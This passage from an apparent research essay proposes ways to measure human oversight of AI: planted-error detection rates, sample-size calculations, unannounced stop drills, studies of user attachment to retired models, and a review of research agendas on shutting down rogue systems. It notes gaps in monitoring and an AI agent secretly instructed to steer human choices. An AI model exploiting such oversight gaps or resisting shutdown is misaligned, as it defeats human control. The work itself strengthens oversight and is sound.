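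The two times in the table are easy to confuse. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the time from an agent's action to an alert, from the alert to a human review, and from the review to a fix. In OpenAI's incident of 20 September, the last stage was by far the longest, but the published times don't show how much of it people spent deciding and how much stopping the run by hand. Clearer authority would speed up the decision and better engineering would speed up the halt, so a company should also record when someone gives the order to stop.

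When a trigger occurs and nobody orders a stop, there is no decision time to record. An average based only on the orders people gave would therefore leave out the worst failures. It is better to report the share of triggers that led to an order within the time limit.

Times measured on quiet days can also be misleading. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts of AI activity a week. At that pace, an incident that produced 5,000 alerts would take them 100 weeks. They would presumably work faster in an emergency, but only a drill with a large number of alerts would show how much faster.

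Hours on the fallback are worth counting only while the work, including any backlog, meets a standard set beforehand.

Time until reversal needs the most careful handling. Suppose an organisation has made five stops. It reversed three after 3, 10 and 20 days, and the other two are still in force after 60. The three reversed stops lasted 11 days on average, but the average for all five is already more than 30. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, handles such unfinished cases correctly. A longer stop also isn't necessarily better. If the hospital's vendor finds and fixes the fault in two days, restarting on the third day is a success. The organisation should record whether each restart met the agreed terms, and count only those that didn't as failures to hold the stop.

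### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose the hospital group wants to know whether its overseers' detection rate has fallen from 80% to 70% since last year. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, which statisticians call 80% power, and at most a 5% chance of reporting a change when there was none. If the two rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of planted errors it needs in each period is roughly

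n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve for a 5% significance level and 80% power. An overseer who sees two planted errors a day would need 145 working days to complete one period, and her detection rate could change again in that time. Smaller falls in the detection rate take far longer to detect.

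| Fall in detection rate | Planted errors per period | Working days for one overseer at two a day |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 80 | 40 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 145 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 545 |

The hospital therefore has to pool results. Ten overseers who each see two planted errors a day would reach 290 in 15 working days.

This calculation assumes that the results are independent, meaning that catching one planted error doesn't make catching another more or less likely. That is unlikely, because some overseers are better than others, everyone has bad weeks, and colleagues may warn each other about a test. If results from the same overseer have a correlation of only 0.05, and each overseer sees 29 planted errors, the hospital needs 1 + 28 × 0.05 = 2.4 times as many errors, or about 700. Testing the same ten overseers more often wouldn't be enough, because even an unlimited number of errors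 would give only as much information as 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 independent ones. The hospital needs about 24 overseers with 29 errors each. If the same people take part in both periods, the lasting differences between them cancel out and the hospital can manage with fewer.

The hospital also needs to measure its overseers' sensitivity, d′, to tell whether they have become worse at recognising errors or just more reluctant to object. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. Two such tests would have about a 75% chance of detecting a decline like that of the pharmacist whose d′ fell from 2.49 to 1.56.

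People at AI companies also see very little of what their agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. If the company planted flaws at random in its agents' work, hardly any would reach a human reviewer unless the filters selected them. The company would therefore need one test of the whole review process and another that gives flawed transcripts directly to reviewers. If the monitors and filters pass 90% of the flaws to reviewers, and reviewers catch 80% of those, the whole process catches 72%.

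### Does using a system make people slower to stop it?

An experiment could test the claim that long use and attachment make people less ready to stop a system. Researchers would recruit 400 adults for four weeks of paid office work, such as sorting customers' complaints. They would randomly assign half to use an AI assistant throughout and half to use ordinary software until the last day, when they would switch to an assistant. Half of each group would get a warm assistant that behaves like a friend, and half a plain one with the same abilities. Enrolling everyone for four weeks avoids comparing people who would commit to a month with people who signed up for a day.

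On the last day, participants would see clear evidence that the assistant was sending customers' private details to a stranger. They could stop it, but they would then have to finish the work by hand and would probably lose a bonus. The hypothesis is that long use and a warm manner would each make people more likely to leave the assistant on. The main outcome would be whether each person stopped it within ten minutes. Those who did would still have a restart button as complaints came in, and the researchers would record who pressed it.

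With 400 people, the experiment could detect if either long use or warmth raised the share who left the assistant on from 10% to 20%. Testing whether warmth has a larger effect after long use would take about four times as many people.

The main confounder is practical dependence. Four weeks with an assistant may make people slower by hand, so they would lose more by stopping it even if they felt no attachment to it. The researchers could time everyone working by hand shortly before the last day and adjust each person's target so that everyone would lose about the same amount. They would also have to check that the warm assistant had produced more attachment, since they would be randomly assigning warmth, not attachment.

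The experiment would encourage participants to form a bond and then give them a reason to break it. Researchers should exclude people at high risk of distress and get participants' consent to possible deception. The leak must be fictitious, and researchers should tell participants the truth immediately afterwards.

### Does overseeing wear people down?

A longer study could test Mitchell and colleagues' hypothesis that extended use of AI weakens the abilities oversight depends on. Gan and Gan propose testing it with a stepped-wedge trial, in which every team eventually receives an AI checking tool, but in random order. For example, twelve teams of pharmacists could start using the tool two at a time, every two months. At each date, researchers would compare the teams that had the tool with those still waiting. New prescribing rules would affect both groups, so researchers wouldn't mistake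 the effect of the rules for an effect of the tool.

The study would measure how well the pharmacists detected errors without the tool, on cases they hadn't seen before, because testing them with it could hide the problem. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a very good checking tool caught 99.3% of errors while the tool worked but only 21.5% when it first failed. With a weaker tool, the figures were 86.8% and 75.0%. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but they show how a better tool can leave people less prepared to work without it.

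Researchers should record how much checking people actually do by hand. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots practise manual flying. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

Staff turnover is the main confounder, because bored overseers may leave and those who stay may be unusually good or passive. Researchers should ask people who leave to take a final test. They could also give extra practice to a random half of the teams. If detection declined only in the teams without it, loss of practice would be the likely cause. With only twelve teams and imprecise tests, the study could reveal a large decline but might miss a gradual one.

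Employees may not feel free to refuse a study that their employer supports. The researchers should therefore withhold individual scores from managers and let people withdraw without giving a reason. They should also use copies of old cases, so that no patient waits for medicine while a pharmacist takes a test.

### Do organisations stop a system in time?

Unannounced stop drills could test whether making a stop the default works outside aviation. Twenty hospitals would each hold one drill. Ten of them, chosen at random, would then adopt a rule that staff must stop the agent after an alarm unless they can show that the alarm is false. All twenty would hold another drill six months later. The hypothesis is that the new rule makes people order stops sooner. The main outcome would be whether each hospital confirmed a halt within 30 minutes. The study would also record separately how long staff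 took to notice the problem, decide to stop the agent and carry out the stop.

Twenty hospitals may be too few, because even if the rule raised the success rate from 30% to 90%, a standard exact test would miss the difference about a third of the time. The times contain more information than a pass or fail, but a regulator or professional body would probably still have to recruit more hospitals.

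The hospitals without the new rule show how much staff improve just from having done a drill before. They don't control for leaks about the date of the second drill, which are the main confounder. If managers who are proud of the new rule warn their staff about that drill, the rule will look better than it is. Someone outside each hospital should choose the date, and the researchers should ask staff afterwards whether they had guessed it.

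A longer version could test whether people keep the agent off. After the halt, the hospital would use its fallback for three days while a senior manager who knew about the test repeatedly asked for the agent back. The researchers would record whether anyone gave in before the hospital had met its restart terms. This would measure what Kim calls reactivation resistance more closely than any questionnaire could, though many real stops last much longer than three days.

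A drill takes staff away from patients and can put their care at risk, so a hospital should not run one when it is already short of staff. Researchers should withhold details of individual failures that could help an attacker.

### What do users do when a model is retired?

Scheduled retirements let researchers study how users react to losing a model without having to take it away themselves. Researchers could survey a model's users about their distress before and after its retirement, and compare the change with that among users of a similar model that stayed available. If distress rose by 2 points in the first group and by half a point in the second, the retirement would account for about 1.5 points, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

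The hypothesis is that people who were more attached to the model beforehand will do more to get it back, even if they relied on it for work no more than others did. The outcome should include actions, such as cancelling a subscription, joining a campaign or looking for an unofficial copy, measured after a week, a month and three months.

The first survey has to happen before the company announces the retirement, because the announcement can make people upset or more aware of what they value. It is too late to do this for GPT-4o's removal from OpenAI's API in January 2027. Researchers would do better to recruit a standing panel of people who use many different models and wait for one to be retired.

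Practical loss is the main confounder. Someone may fight for a model because a business depends on it or because its replacement is worse at the job. The survey should ask what people used the model for and whether they could do the same work with its replacement. The researchers also need a plan for helping people in serious distress, and should never ask a company to delay withdrawing a dangerous model for the study. Since users can't restart a model, this study would measure the pressure on a company but not the company's ability to withstand it.

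### Existing research agendas

Most research agendas concentrate on overseeing and stopping AI systems rather than on keeping them switched off. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued that people who train AI systems on human judgements need to know when those judgements go wrong. It proposed experiments in which people played AI systems and debated each other in front of a human judge. This made human error a subject for AI safety research, but the paper examined how well people judge, not whether they can keep a system off.

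The framework by Gaube and colleagues, from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, is closer to what an organisation needs. They tried a template for describing oversight in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Applying it to hiring revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They leave open what monitoring and intervention require, when it is reasonable to make people responsible for oversight, how to preserve those people's expertise, and what to do where meaningful oversight is impossible. They also ask how to evaluate oversight, which the first three measurements would help answer. Several members of the group have public funding, including for a project on the emerging law of oversight, but none of the projects they name is described as being about keeping a system off.

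Kim's *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety* calls for monitoring people as seriously as AI systems. Kim suggests monitoring, among other things, tolerance of ambiguity and "emotional granularity", roughly the ability to tell one's feelings apart. These may matter, but researchers would first have to show that they predict whether people stop a system. Kim had planned a related experiment with 48 people but had not yet run it. With two equal groups, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

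Other research agendas start from how a shutdown would be carried out. Colgan and colleagues include one in their study of whether American officials could cut a rogue system's power. They criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision. But one failure they describe depends on people, who may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A drill could measure how long they take to agree. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, favour building the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI internationally, and then halting frontier development. Such a halt would probably have to survive changes of government. Researchers can't reproduce that in an experiment, so they would have to rely on precedents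 such as the nuclear test moratorium.

Pistillo and colleagues have the most practical agenda. They want the US government to develop a reporting standard that would include the share of planted flaws that both monitors and people miss. They would also plant flawed proposals among the decisions that executives approve. In 86% of cases in a trial they cite, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour.

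Reportedly, outside testers have planted failures to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people behind those monitors. Other industries already test people this way. American airport screeners see fake weapons projected onto their X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples without being told the known results.

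Planted errors can't show how often people miss faults that nobody anticipated. As a complement, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies randomly sample AI-generated work, record whether a person had reviewed each item, and track how long any defects went undiscovered. A rising number of discovered defects could mean that reviewers had become careless or that investigators had started looking harder, so companies would also have to keep their search effort constant.

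### Is it fair to test overseers?

Planted errors, timed decisions and attachment surveys are forms of workplace surveillance. An employer could use the results to dismiss people, set pay or single out those who stop the system too often. If overseers fear this, they may approve more actions to avoid false alarms, which would make the system less safe.

An organisation can test its oversight arrangement without keeping a permanent record of each person. It should tell overseers that it plants errors, though not when, and agree with them or their union in advance how it may use the results. Managers would see only pooled scores. Individual scores would go to the overseer and to somebody outside her chain of command, who would delete them after a fixed period. Where possible, the first response to a poor score should be a break, better information or a lighter workload.

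This protection has limits. In a team of three, everybody may be able to guess whose score pulled down the average. If one pharmacist repeatedly misses lethal doses, patients' safety has to come before her privacy. The organisation should retest her to rule out bad luck, offer training, and move her to other work if the training fails. Some occupations already accept such conditions. American reactor operators, for example, have to pass an operating test every year.

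Attachment surveys are harder to justify as a routine check on employees, because they cover private feelings and nobody has shown that the answers predict whether an overseer will stop a system. Until someone does, the surveys belong in research with volunteers, and employers can learn what they need from drills.

Fairness also requires testing the people in charge. If a hospital counts every error its pharmacists miss but never checks whether the medical director answers the phone, it puts the burden on the people with the least power to fix the oversight arrangements.

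### Other objections

People may work to raise their scores instead of improving safety. In the *EduPanel* experiment, experts caught 29% of the planted errors that were two points from the right rating and 55% of those that were four points away. A manager with a target for detection could meet it by planting more obvious errors. A target for fast stops could encourage needless stops. The organisation can make this harder by having an outsider choose the errors, keeping their difficulty steady, and reporting false alarms alongside detections. It should also avoid tying bonuses to any of the five numbers. These steps don't remove the problem entirely, which is another reason to compare the scores with defects found later.

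Laboratory experiments also have low stakes. A participant might lose a small bonus, while an executive might lose a billion-dollar product, and no real customers suffer if nobody stops a simulated leak. The share of participants who fail to act is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen at an AI company. But an experiment can still show whether long use of an AI system makes people slower to act, and drills can then test whether the same thing happens at work. Drills are also biased, since people who suspect a test are likely to pay more attention than usual.

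A more serious difficulty is that AI may change faster than researchers can finish a long study. According to Pistillo and colleagues, frontier AI companies expect that between 2027 and 2028 AI agents will become able to develop their successors without human involvement. If a three-year study of overseers began now, it would end after that. OpenAI's planned automatic shutdowns would also remove people from some of the decisions that researchers want to time.

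Researchers can publish results every few months and test the AI tool on the same cases as its overseers, to distinguish changes in the tool from changes in the people. They can also begin with the quickest studies. A hospital or an AI company can hold a stop drill next month, and the result will be useful even if the organization replaces the system a year later. Some findings should hold for later models, because people will still have to decide whether to restart a system after an automatic shutdown, and they may be tired, short of practice or under pressure from a manager who wants it running again.
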